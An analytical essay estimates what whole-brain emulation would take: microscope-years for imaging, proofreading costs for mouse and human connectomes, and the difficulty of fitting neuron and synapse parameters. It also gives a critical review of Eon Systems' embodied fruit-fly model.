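The unit for comparing these methods is the scope-year, the output of one microscope running for one year. The number of scope-years needed to image a human brain is the brain's volume, taken here as 1.2 million cubic millimetres, divided by the volume one microscope can image in a year.

Estimates for electron microscopy start from the mouse brain. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that 20 microscopes would need about five years to image one, or 100 microscope-years. A more optimistic assumption of four years gives 80. Both figures are plausible for current machines. A mouse brain's 500 cubic millimetres contain 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measuring 10 nanometres per side. A microscope that recorded 200 million voxels a second without stopping would finish in 79 years, and one that recorded 160 million would take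 99. These are projections, since nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

A human brain is 2,400 times larger than this mouse brain, so imaging one would take 192,000 microscope-years by the optimistic estimate and 240,000 by Wellcome's.

LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in six and a half hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope running continuously would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year and take about 890,000 years to image a human brain. The technique is slower per microscope than electron microscopy, but its microscopes are generally much cheaper and simpler.

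Light microscopes designed for large samples already record voxels about 56 times as fast. If they could do so at LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

| Method | Tissue per microscope per year (mm³) | Scope-years for a human brain | Microscopes for a ten-year scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, Wellcome projection | 5 | 240,000 | 24,000 |
| Electron microscopy, optimistic projection | 6.25 | 192,000 | 19,200 |
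| LICONN as demonstrated | 1.35 | 890,000 | 89,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | 75 | 16,000 | 1,600 |

The last row is the least reliable because it combines one instrument's speed with another's resolution. The fast microscopes' resolution is too coarse for complete tracing. Builders would have to expand the tissue further or use higher-resolution lenses, which usually image a smaller area at a time. If that worked, imaging would need a large factory's worth of equipment but no new physics. Three rounds of staining would roughly triple the total to 48,000 scope-years, still a quarter of the optimistic figure for electron microscopy.

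All four rows are based on microscopes that run without stopping and never need to repeat an image. They also leave out tissue handling. A human brain cut into one-millimetre cubes makes 1.2 million blocks. If each block needed an hour and a half of manual work, the total would be about 900 person-years. The blocks would fill about five cubic metres after swelling sixteenfold in each direction. That is manageable, but every block has to come through intact if the goal is to emulate a particular person.

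Resolution matters even more than these overheads, because the number of voxels is inversely proportional to the cube of their width. At the same recording speed, changing from 10-nanometre to 15-nanometre voxels would cut the imaging time by 70%, while changing from 10 to 5 nanometres would multiply it by eight.

### The size of the raw data

Imaging one cubic millimetre of brain at 10 nanometres and one byte per voxel produces a petabyte of data. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would produce about 500 petabytes (0.5 exabytes), which matches Wellcome's estimate. A human brain would produce about 1.2 million petabytes (1.2 zettabytes), or between 1 and 1.5 zettabytes across the range of adult brain volumes. Any extra colours for molecular labels would add to this.

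A ten-year scan would generate nearly 4 terabytes every second. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping all the raw images would cost nearly $290 billion a year. Builders would have to compress the images heavily, or trace the neurons as the data arrived and delete most of the images. Compressing them a hundredfold would cut the cost to about $2.9 billion a year. Deleting them is riskier because tracing software still makes mistakes, and the scan would have destroyed the brain, leaving the images as the only record of it.

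*The Extremely Brilliant Brain* presents a microscale dataset of a whole human brain, from a 63-year-old man who had donated his body. A voxel one micrometre across has the same volume as a million 10-nanometre voxels, so a scan at that scale can show how the brain is organised but can't follow its finest wiring.

### Scanning a living brain

No method of imaging the brain from outside the head comes close to synaptic resolution. One that did could scan the brain without destroying it, which would avoid many of the problems of consent and the need to preserve the tissue before it decays.

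Magnetic resonance imaging detects a signal from the hydrogen nuclei in each voxel, so a smaller voxel gives a weaker signal. Shrinking a voxel from 100 micrometres across, which is already very fine for a living human brain, to 10 nanometres would cut the signal by a factor of a trillion. Repeating the scan doesn't help enough, because the signal-to-noise ratio improves only with the square root of the number of repetitions. Two-photon microscopes can resolve about a micrometre in living tissue but reach only about a millimetre deep before the light scatters too much. An electron beam normally requires a vacuum and very thin samples. X-rays penetrate well, but finer detail requires a dose that living tissue couldn't survive.

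Proponents of nanoscale devices reply that the instruments could go inside the brain. In a 2013 paper on the prospects for emulation over the following fifty years, Eth, Foust and Whale considered probes that would collect data throughout a living brain. Each probe would sit close to the cells it measured, so scattering would matter much less. They ranked the development of these probes as one of the two biggest uncertainties in their forecast.

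Simple arithmetic supports them on two points. One device per neuron, each a micrometre across, would take up about 86 cubic millimetres, less than 0.01% of the brain's volume. Getting the results out also looks possible in principle. Five bytes can identify any one of 86 billion neurons, so listing the partner at each of 10¹⁵ synapses would take about 5 petabytes, which an ordinary data cable could carry in a year.

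Making the measurements is the harder problem. A single device beside each neuron would have to map thousands of synapses spread along branches that can run for centimetres. Putting one at every synapse would require 10¹⁵ devices, which would fill about as much space as the brain if each were a micrometre across, so they would have to be far smaller. They would also need power without heating the tissue, and would have to track their positions to within nanometres while the brain moved with each heartbeat. If the scan took a year, many synapses would change before it finished. Such devices may be possible, but no one has built one that can do the job, so a forecast that relies on them has to include the time it would take to invent them.

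## Turning the images into a wiring diagram

A single neuron appears in the image stack as thousands of separate outlines, which segmentation has to join. In one common approach, a neural network trained on hand-traced examples estimates how likely neighbouring voxels are to lie inside the same cell, and a second program uses those estimates to group the voxels. Most of the groups are fragments of neurons, so more software has to join them into whole cells.

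*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes split errors, which leave pieces of one neuron unconnected, and merge errors, which join pieces of different neurons.

A split usually removes only the synapses on the missing piece from the map, but a merge can do much more damage. Suppose two neurons each have 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Each provides a million routes from an input to an output, or two million in total. If the software merges them, the map shows one cell with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, which makes four million routes. Half of those routes don't exist in the brain, but an emulation built from the map would send signals along them too. Developers therefore often have the software divide the images into too many fragments at first, then join only the ones that clearly belong together.

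Some merges remain. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert checked 500 neurons of one type and found six (1.2%) merged with another cell or a piece of axon. The same rate in a human brain would affect about a billion neurons.

Many errors begin with damage to the tissue or gaps in the images. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* examined the causes of 100 randomly chosen segmentation errors in a mouse brain and found that the most common was several missing slices in a row. Better software can bridge one lost slice, but its accuracy drops sharply when a fibre disappears for several slices and could match multiple fibres on the other side.

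### Proofreading

Schons reports that finding and correcting these errors by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and more branched. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* that, in one release of data from a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 1,500 proofread cells had required more than a million edits, or nearly 700 per cell. If each cell took 40 hours, proofreaders spent about three and a half minutes on each edit.

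At 40 hours per neuron, a human brain would take 3.4 trillion hours, or a year of work for 1.7 billion people. Many neurons are small and would take less time, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave 17 million person-years of work.

Automation already helps with the easier corrections. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software used on images of a male fly's nervous system and estimates that it could provide 90% of the value of guided proofreading at 80% lower cost. The software also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. This raised the completeness of the connections by only 1.3 percentage points, because most of what was still missing was in very small pieces.

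### What researchers have mapped

The first worm connectome took 16 years. Researchers have since completed connectomes of nine more worms and two fruit flies, but they have mapped only pieces of mammal brains.

| Tissue | Cells | Synapses | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 neurons | about 5,000 chemical synapses | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | about 140,000 neurons | about 50 million | Complete |
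| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | more than 200,000 cells | about 500 million | Partly proofread |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | about 57,000 cells | about 150 million | Partly proofread |

The cell counts for the two mammals include glia. The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, which was funded by the US intelligence community's research agency and also recorded neural activity in the same tissue. The team had to divide the block and reconstruct the parts separately because slices were lost. The 1,500 cells in that release make up less than 1% of the total.

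The fly maps are the best evidence that the process can work for a whole brain. The most recent one covers a male's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that technicians cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that fly wiring is largely consistent from one animal to the next, though about 0.5% of neurons have developmental wiring defects. This consistency is encouraging for a generic emulation, whose builders would combine data from several individuals.

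### The cost of each neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. They estimate roughly $100 per neuron for recent larval zebrafish projects, although proofreaders were still working on those maps in 2025. Schons also gives a figure of roughly $100 per neuron for small organisms such as flies, but he estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents.

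A billion-dollar project could afford about $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. Multiplying each price by 86 billion neurons shows how far a human connectome is from that budget:

| Cost per neuron | Cost of a human connectome |
|---|---|
| $16,500 (first worm) | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 (rodent, proofreading only) | $86 trillion |
| $100 (recent small organisms) | $8.6 trillion |
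| $10 (target for a mouse) | $860 billion |
| $0.01 (target for a human) | $860 million |

The cost fell about 165-fold in roughly 40 years. At that average rate, going from $100 to $0.01 would take another 70 years. Starting from $100 is also optimistic, because a human neuron is far larger than a fly's and takes longer to trace. A human connectome in the next few decades therefore depends on costs falling much faster, which requires removing most of the human labour.

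### Two estimates for a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, published an estimate of the cost and time needed to produce a complete mouse connectome. Schons summarises it as $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. In 2026 he gave his own estimate of about $100 million and five years.

The summary of Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or about three hours for each of its 70 million neurons. This may have been too low for the methods of the time, since some neurons have taken 40 hours. Researchers at Google take the report's lower estimate to be 300,000 person-years, which allows almost nine hours per neuron.

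Schons attributes the change to three advances: expansion microscopy, Google's AI system PATHFINDER, and protein barcodes from the non-profit E11 Bio. Expansion microscopy would mainly make the images cheaper. The other two would have to remove nearly all the proofreading.

### PATHFINDER

PATHFINDER first divides the image volume into many more fragments than there are neurons, then tries different ways of joining them. A classifier called SHAPE checks whether each result looks like a real neuron. Its training examples were axons that people had proofread and impossible shapes made by sticking unrelated pieces together. SHAPE can reject a merge because the combined cell has an unlikely shape, even if the images at the join look fine.

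The published tests used electron microscope images of one block of mouse cortex. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that PATHFINDER left 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon. Adding millions of computer-generated neuron fragments to SHAPE's training data reduced this to 0.76. At that rate, the reconstruction of a ten-millimetre axon would still contain seven or eight errors on average.

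PATHFINDER's developers estimate that it makes proofreading a mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier projections. That would reduce the work from 300,000 person-years to about 3,600, or roughly six minutes per neuron. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 years of full-time work. This is close to the developers' estimate, so Schons's figure appears to be the speed of people correcting PATHFINDER's output rather than of the software working alone.

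Six minutes looks optimistic. Rieger and colleagues note that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds several kilometres of neural wiring, which means millions of remaining errors. A brain 500 times that size would have at least a billion. To correct them all in 3,600 person-years, proofreaders would have to fix one about every 25 seconds, compared with about three and a half minutes per edit in the rough calculation for MICrONS. They could skip errors on short twigs with few synapses, and better tools would speed up the rest. But the 84-fold saving is a projection from one block of cortex, and no one has tested it on a whole mammalian brain.

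The training and validation axons also came from the same block. Other regions have differently shaped neurons, and another laboratory's tissue may have different staining or more missing slices. Results on human tissue have been worse. *RoboEM* describes a tool that followed broken axons through part of the human sample and reduced splits from 65 to 28 per millimetre. That test started from an older segmentation, so newer software might do much better, but a human project can't assume the mouse error rate.

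Januszewski and Rieger, two of PATHFINDER's developers, wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing entire mammalian brains "remains far out of reach". *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) still calls proofreading the "rate-limiting step". The team has released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps for training new software, which may help that software work across different tissues.

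### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers inject a living mouse's brain with a mixture of harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 tagged proteins. Each infected neuron takes up a random selection of the viruses and fills its branches with the corresponding proteins. After the mouse dies, the researchers expand the tissue and use antibodies to see which tags each piece of neuron contains. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same combination of tags, they probably belong to the same cell.

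Eighteen tags allow 2¹⁸ combinations, or about 262,000, which is far fewer than the number of neurons in a mouse. However, two cells with the same barcode can be confused only if their branches come close together. The bigger problem so far is that many cells carry no tags. Park and colleagues tested the method on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Of the 298 cell bodies in the sample, 146 carried at least one tag, and 80% of those had a unique barcode, so barcodes alone could identify only about 40% of all the cells.

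With barcodes, the expected distance that software could trace a labelled neuron without an error was eight times as long as with single-colour light microscope images. Because the baseline wasn't electron microscopy, this gain can't be multiplied by PATHFINDER's. The barcodes also let the software rejoin fragments automatically. In one test region, this cut the split-error score from 0.144 to 0.057 but raised the merge-error score from 0.010 to 0.029 (lower is better for both). In an emulation, the false connections would offset some of the benefit of repairing the splits.

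Barcodes would be harder to use in people. Neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so someone would have to deliver the genes throughout a person's brain before death. A brain already in storage can't be labelled this way. PATHFINDER needs only images, so it is a more likely route to a human connectome, even if barcodes prove better in mice.

### Does the saving add up to $100 million?

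E11 Bio (2024) gives a breakdown of Wellcome's estimate that includes $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. The company expects its light microscopes to cut imaging costs to a tenth, and more efficient software to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. Combining those expectations with PATHFINDER's 84-fold saving gives the following totals for a mouse:

| Step | Wellcome's estimate | With the claimed savings |
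|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million |
| Total | about $8–22 billion | about $110–360 million |

Schons's $100 million is therefore just below the most optimistic total. Later in the same essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions", which fits the calculation better, and that later ones would cost tens of millions. Even the higher figure depends on savings that nobody has demonstrated together, because the cheap images come from light microscopes and the published PATHFINDER results come from electron microscopes.

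A mouse connectome for less than a billion dollars now looks plausible. Proofreading is projected to cost $1 to $4 per neuron, within the $10 target. But if PATHFINDER achieved only a tenth of its projected saving, proofreading alone would cost $830 million to $2.5 billion.

A human connectome would remain much more expensive. Multiplying the mouse proofreading cost by 2,400, the ratio of the two brain volumes, gives $200 billion to $600 billion, or about $2 to $7 per neuron. That is still several hundred times the $0.01 target. Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion in total, but he multiplies the mouse cost by only 1,000, which is close to the ratio of neuron counts. Tracing effort depends more on fibre length and the volume the fibres fill, so his multiplier is probably too small.

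### BRAIN CONNECTS

BRAIN CONNECTS is the main public programme working towards a mouse connectome. The US National Institutes of Health launched it in 2023 with about $150 million over five years for its first 11 projects. It aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. The initial funding is near the low end of the projected cost range for a whole mouse connectome, but it also has to pay for developing the methods.

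Other funders are working towards the same goal. Wellcome awarded a grant in 2024 for work on complete vertebrate and mammalian brains (Wellcome, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, 2024), and Google has begun mapping a small section of mouse brain. If the American infrastructure is ready in 2033 and the mapping then takes the five years that Schons expects, the first mouse connectome would be finished in about 2038. Wellcome's 2023 goal of 10 to 15 years would put it between 2033 and 2038.

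## Working out how the connected neurons behave

A connectome shows which neurons can influence each other, but not when they will fire. To emulate a brain, researchers also need to know how quickly each neuron reacts and how strong each synapse is, and nobody has yet worked this out for a whole brain, even a worm's.

### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produces spikes. Input pushes the cell's voltage up, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting level:

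τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

Here V is the voltage and I(t) is the current arriving at time t. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron spikes and its voltage drops to a reset level. The builder has to choose these parameters:

- τ, the time constant, which sets how slowly the voltage leaks away (about 37% of a disturbance remains after one time constant);
- V_rest, the resting voltage;
- R, the resistance, which sets how far a given current moves the voltage;
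- the threshold and the reset level;
- the refractory period, a short pause after each spike.

Every synapse adds at least one more parameter, its weight, which is how much one incoming spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage. The weight is negative if the synapse is inhibitory.

Suppose neuron A excites neuron B through one synapse. B spikes when its voltage is 10 millivolts above rest, then returns to rest. A fires every 20 milliseconds, and each spike adds 6 millivolts to B. If B's time constant is 10 milliseconds, B loses 86% of each jump before the next one arrives. Its voltage never gets more than about 7 millivolts above rest, so it never fires. If the time constant is 40 milliseconds, B keeps 61% between spikes. Its voltage reaches 6 millivolts, then 9.6, and the next spike takes it over the threshold. B now fires once for every three spikes from A, although an electron microscope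 would show the same cells and synapse in both cases.

| B's time constant | Jump per spike | If A fires every 20 ms | If A fires every 30 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 6 mV | B is silent | B is silent |
| 40 ms | 6 mV | B fires on every third spike | B fires on every third spike |
| 10 ms | 8.7 mV | B fires on every third spike | B is silent |

The last two rows show why recordings don't always reveal how fast a neuron is or how strong its synapse is. As long as A fires every 20 milliseconds, a slow neuron with a weak synapse and a fast neuron with a strong one produce identical spikes. A model fitted with the wrong pair of values would match the data perfectly but fail as soon as A slowed down.

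### Fitting parameters to recordings

To fit a model, builders start with rough parameter values, give the model the same input the animal received, and measure how far its activity differs from the recording. They then adjust the parameters to shrink the difference, and repeat. Newer software can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the difference, as programs do when training artificial neural networks. This makes it practical to adjust many parameters at once. The builders hold back part of the recording to check the fitted model.

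Patch clamping gives the most detailed data on a single neuron. A researcher seals a glass electrode onto the cell and measures its electrical response to known currents. The method works on only one or a few cells at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that in the worm it also requires cutting through the animal's outer layer and holding it still, so nobody can patch a neuron while the worm crawls. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began building a digital worm in 2011, had such recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and borrowed values from related channels in other species.

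Most models contain a mixture of measured, borrowed and fitted values. Fitting more of them can hide errors, because a model with enough free parameters can match a short recording even when the parameter values are wrong.

### How much of a brain researchers have recorded

To record thousands of neurons at once, researchers mostly use proteins that glow when calcium enters an active cell. Calcium levels change much more slowly than voltage, so several spikes can blur into one flash. Voltage-sensitive proteins can reveal single spikes, but their signals are weaker and the microscope has to take hundreds of images a second.

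| Animal | Neurons recorded together | Share of the total | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 150 | about half | 1.7 images a second, 16 minutes per animal |
| Zebrafish larva, calcium | about 80,000 | about 80% | about one image a second, head held still |
| Zebrafish larva, voltage | 25,000–33,000 | 25–33% | data from one fish, head held still |
| Mouse | about 1 million | about 1.4% | part of the cortex only, individual spikes blurred |
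| Human | tiny patches | close to zero | only during medical treatment |

Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording from any organism that captured more than 90% of its neurons individually. Even their figure for worms, about 150 head neurons in freely moving animals, may be too high. Schons says researchers have captured half the neurons only in immobilised worms, and less than a third in worms that can move freely.

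The gap is far larger for mammals. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. By Schons's figures, the best optical recordings of mouse cortex collect 1 million to 20 million measurements a second. That rate would have to rise at least 700-fold to cover a mouse brain and 860,000-fold to cover a human one.

Physical limits make those gains unlikely. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and light scatters before it reaches deep neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of single neurons in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

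The builders of a human emulation will therefore have to infer most neurons' behaviour from the scan. A program trained on the combined recordings and maps that Zanichelli and colleagues want from small animals could learn to predict neurons' activity from their anatomy, and builders could then apply it to a scanned human brain. Nobody has such a program, and one that worked for a fish might fail on human neurons. This makes the timing of this step harder to predict than that of imaging, where builders can at least calculate how many microscopes they need.

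### Why stimulating a neuron tells more than watching it

If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third neuron may be driving both. More hours of the same recording won't distinguish these possibilities, but an experimenter can make one neuron fire on its own and see whether the other responds.

Stimulation can also distinguish the two pairs of parameters in the example above. Stimulating A every 30 milliseconds silences the fast version of B but not the slow one. Without stimulation, an animal might never produce this input.

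The usual tool is optogenetics. Researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use flashes of light to make them fire or stop firing. In the worm, they can do this to single identified neurons while filming the others. Zanichelli and colleagues say that reliably controlling single neurons is still difficult in zebrafish, and that experimenters usually stimulate whole regions.

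### The worm

In the largest experiment of this kind, Randi and colleagues (2023) mapped signals between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons. The worm's roughly 300 neurons form about 90,000 pairs, counting each direction separately, so the map covers about a quarter of them. Many of the fast responses depended on dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides. This suggests that neuropeptides aren't only slow background influences.

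BAAIWorm, a 2024 model with 136 neurons and a simulated body, shows what fitting can achieve without such data. Its builders gave each neuron many compartments and drew on 14 types of ion channel. They checked five representative neurons against patch-clamp recordings, then assigned parameters to the rest according to their functional group. They then searched for synaptic strengths that made the network's activity resemble calcium recordings. The model steers its body towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag.

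BAAIWorm's builders compared the model with real worms by measuring how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was off by about 0.28. This is a moderate match, and the builders had tuned the synapses to achieve it, so it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to something new. BAAIWorm also covers less than half of the worm's neurons, too few for a minimal brain emulation.

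Another approach leaves out the biology and trains an artificial network to predict the recordings. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms, training on the first half of each recording and testing on the second. Their networks predicted activity reasonably well for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues used the rate at which errors fell with more data to estimate that extending the forecast from 20 time steps to 180, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even if this worked, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the method doesn't make the network's internal workings match the worm's.

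### The zebrafish larva

ZAPBench, a dataset and benchmark released in 2025, tests the same kind of forecasting on a vertebrate. Researchers held the head of one larval zebrafish still and recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons about once a second for two hours. The fish saw moving stripes, drifting dots, flashes and other images. Electrodes on its motor nerves detected its attempts to swim, and those attempts changed what it saw.

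Immer and colleagues then trained a network on about 1.4 hours of this recording, covering eight of the nine conditions, to predict the next images of the brain. In the ninth condition, it predicted one step ahead better than it made longer forecasts. Pre-training it on recordings from two other fish didn't help. That is only one attempt, but a generic emulation requires data from one animal to be useful for modelling another.

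ZAPBench matters for emulation mainly because researchers also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the fish's connectome to appear in about a year. With the activity recordings and the connectome, modellers could test whether knowing a fish's wiring improves predictions of that fish's brain activity.

An earlier test on a small circuit gives some reason for optimism. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in a larval fish's brainstem, including those that hold the eyes steady after each movement. They built a very simple model in which the strength of each connection depended on its number of synapses. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varied across neurons recorded in 20 others. However, holding the eyes still is an unusually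 simple job, and the researchers also used earlier experiments to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit.

### The fruit fly

Research on the fly is the best evidence that wiring can provide much of the information that recordings can't. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the connectome of the adult fly brain into a network of integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses. To decide whether a connection excites or inhibits, they used software that infers a neuron's chemical messenger from images of the neuron. They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which other neurons responded.

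The model identified neurons that respond to taste and are needed to start feeding, and it did similarly well for a circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test so that it wouldn't interfere. A living fly's brain is always active, and the same sugar may not make the fly eat if it isn't hungry.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took a different approach to the fly's visual system. They fixed the wiring of 64 cell types from the connectome and trained the unknown parameters until the network could detect motion, as the real circuit does. Its predictions then matched recordings from dozens of experiments. This method could fill in parameters that nobody can measure, but only where researchers know precisely what task a circuit performs, as they do for a motion detector but not for most of the human cortex.

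Futurism reports that the Shiu model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, has since connected the model to a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claims "91% behavior accuracy" for the model.

Neither account explains the calculation, and Eon's technical description of the embodied fly gives no accuracy figure. The 2024 experiments tested predictions about particular neurons, such as whether activating one would trigger feeding, so the percentages most likely describe how many of those predictions were correct. They can't mean that the model reproduces 91% of what a fly does, since it has no flight, courtship or learning. Such a score also depends on the mix of cases tested. If only 10 of 100 tested neurons trigger feeding, a model that predicted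 no feeding for every neuron would be 90% accurate.

### Eon's embodied fly

In early March 2026, Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, while dots representing its brain flicker beside it. Andregg announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the process behind the video. Touching virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the Shiu model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates it into instructions such as "turn", "go forward" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

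Eon chose by hand which neurons to read and how strongly each one should affect the body. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon uses only a few of them. Eon also feeds the output of the Lappalainen visual model into the brain, but calls this activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

Measured against the survey's conditions for a minimal brain emulation, the fly does better than its critics might expect:

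| Condition | Eon's fly |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the brain's neurons | Met, with about 140,000 |
| Accurate connectome | Largely met, though synapse counts stand in for measured strengths |
| Diverse cell types | Mostly unmet, since the main model separates little beyond excitatory and inhibitory cells |
| At least point neurons | Met |
| Timescale of spikes | Met inside the brain, but brain and body exchange signals only every 15 ms |

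The Shiu model already met these conditions to the same extent in 2024, before it had a body. The conditions are also only entry conditions and don't test accuracy. Shiu has a stake in how readers judge the result, since he coauthored the 2025 survey that set out the conditions and holds equity in Eon.

The body's value as evidence is doubtful. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's system models none of them. Because the controllers can already produce walking and grooming, the brain model could be replaced by a short script that makes the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk, and the video would look much the same.

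A preprint that appeared two weeks later makes this objection more concrete. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how researchers used a neural network based on a worm's connectome to drive a digital fly's body. If worm wiring can drive a fly's body, a fly-like walk is poor evidence that fly wiring is responsible. The comparison isn't exact, because the sphinx relied on deep learning, while Eon left the brain model untrained and read from neurons with known roles in living flies. Eon could answer the objection directly by shuffling the connections in its model and showing that the behaviour breaks down.

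Eon's model includes estimates of neurotransmitters and connection strengths, but they come from images and synapse counts, not from measurements of how the synapses work. TechYes quotes Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that the model lacks both, which overstates the problem. His claim that the team is not faithfully simulating the fly's brain is better supported.

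Hayworth, an Eon adviser who judged the brain preservation prize, objected to the announcement. He says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg replies that Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. The newer male fly map includes the nerve cord, so a later version could replace some of the trained controllers with modelled neurons. That would test the wiring better, because the model would then have to coordinate the legs itself.

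Eon is much more cautious in its technical post than in its announcement. In the post, Eon calls the fly a research and demonstration platform and says the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover the animal's full behaviour. It also says plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

### Changes that take longer than a spike

Everything so far concerns how a brain responds in its current state. The response also changes that state, and builders need update rules that describe how. These changes happen on several timescales:

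| Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages, as neurons receive input and spike |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with repeated use |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength for longer, which supports learning |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear, altering the wiring |

Researchers understand the fastest changes in neurons best. They have good equations for how a neuron's voltage changes, and can test them with an electrode within seconds. Slower changes are harder to study because they involve longer chains of chemical reactions, including the production of new proteins, and because an experiment has to last as long as the change it measures.

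Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a well-known example of an update rule. A synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. If Δt is the delay from the sender's spike to the receiver's, a common form of the rule is:

- Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive;
- Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative.

The two A values set the largest possible change, and the two τ values set how quickly the effect fades as the time between spikes grows. Rules like this reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in a regular pattern. No one knows whether they also hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life.

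Small errors in these rules add up. If a synapse strengthens by 1.1% each time its two neurons fire together and the model uses 1%, one pairing makes almost no difference, but after 100 the model's synapse is about 10% too weak. A real synapse would eventually stop strengthening, which would limit the error, but the builders would need to know that limit too.

Connectome scans can't reveal the rules by which synapses change, because scanning destroys the tissue. An electron microscope can show how large a synapse was at the moment of fixation, but not how its size was changing. Researchers can compare an animal that learned a task with one that didn't, but the two brains were never identical, so any given synapse might have differed anyway. Microscopes that work on living tissue can image the same spot repeatedly, but they can't image deep into the brain or measure all the molecules that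 govern these changes.

### What a model with frozen synapses could do

A frozen-weights model avoids the problem by never changing its synapses. It might still answer questions using knowledge the brain had before the scan, and hold a few words in mind through continuing neural activity. But it couldn't learn a new colleague's name, improve with practice or remember yesterday's work. People with severe amnesia can converse while forming almost no lasting new memories, but their synapses still adjust from second to second. A fully frozen model lacks even these brief adjustments, so it might stop behaving plausibly within minutes.

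A frozen model could meet the survey's minimal conditions but wouldn't be a generic human emulation, which must be able to learn. Forecasters who accept a frozen model will therefore name an earlier date than those who require learning.

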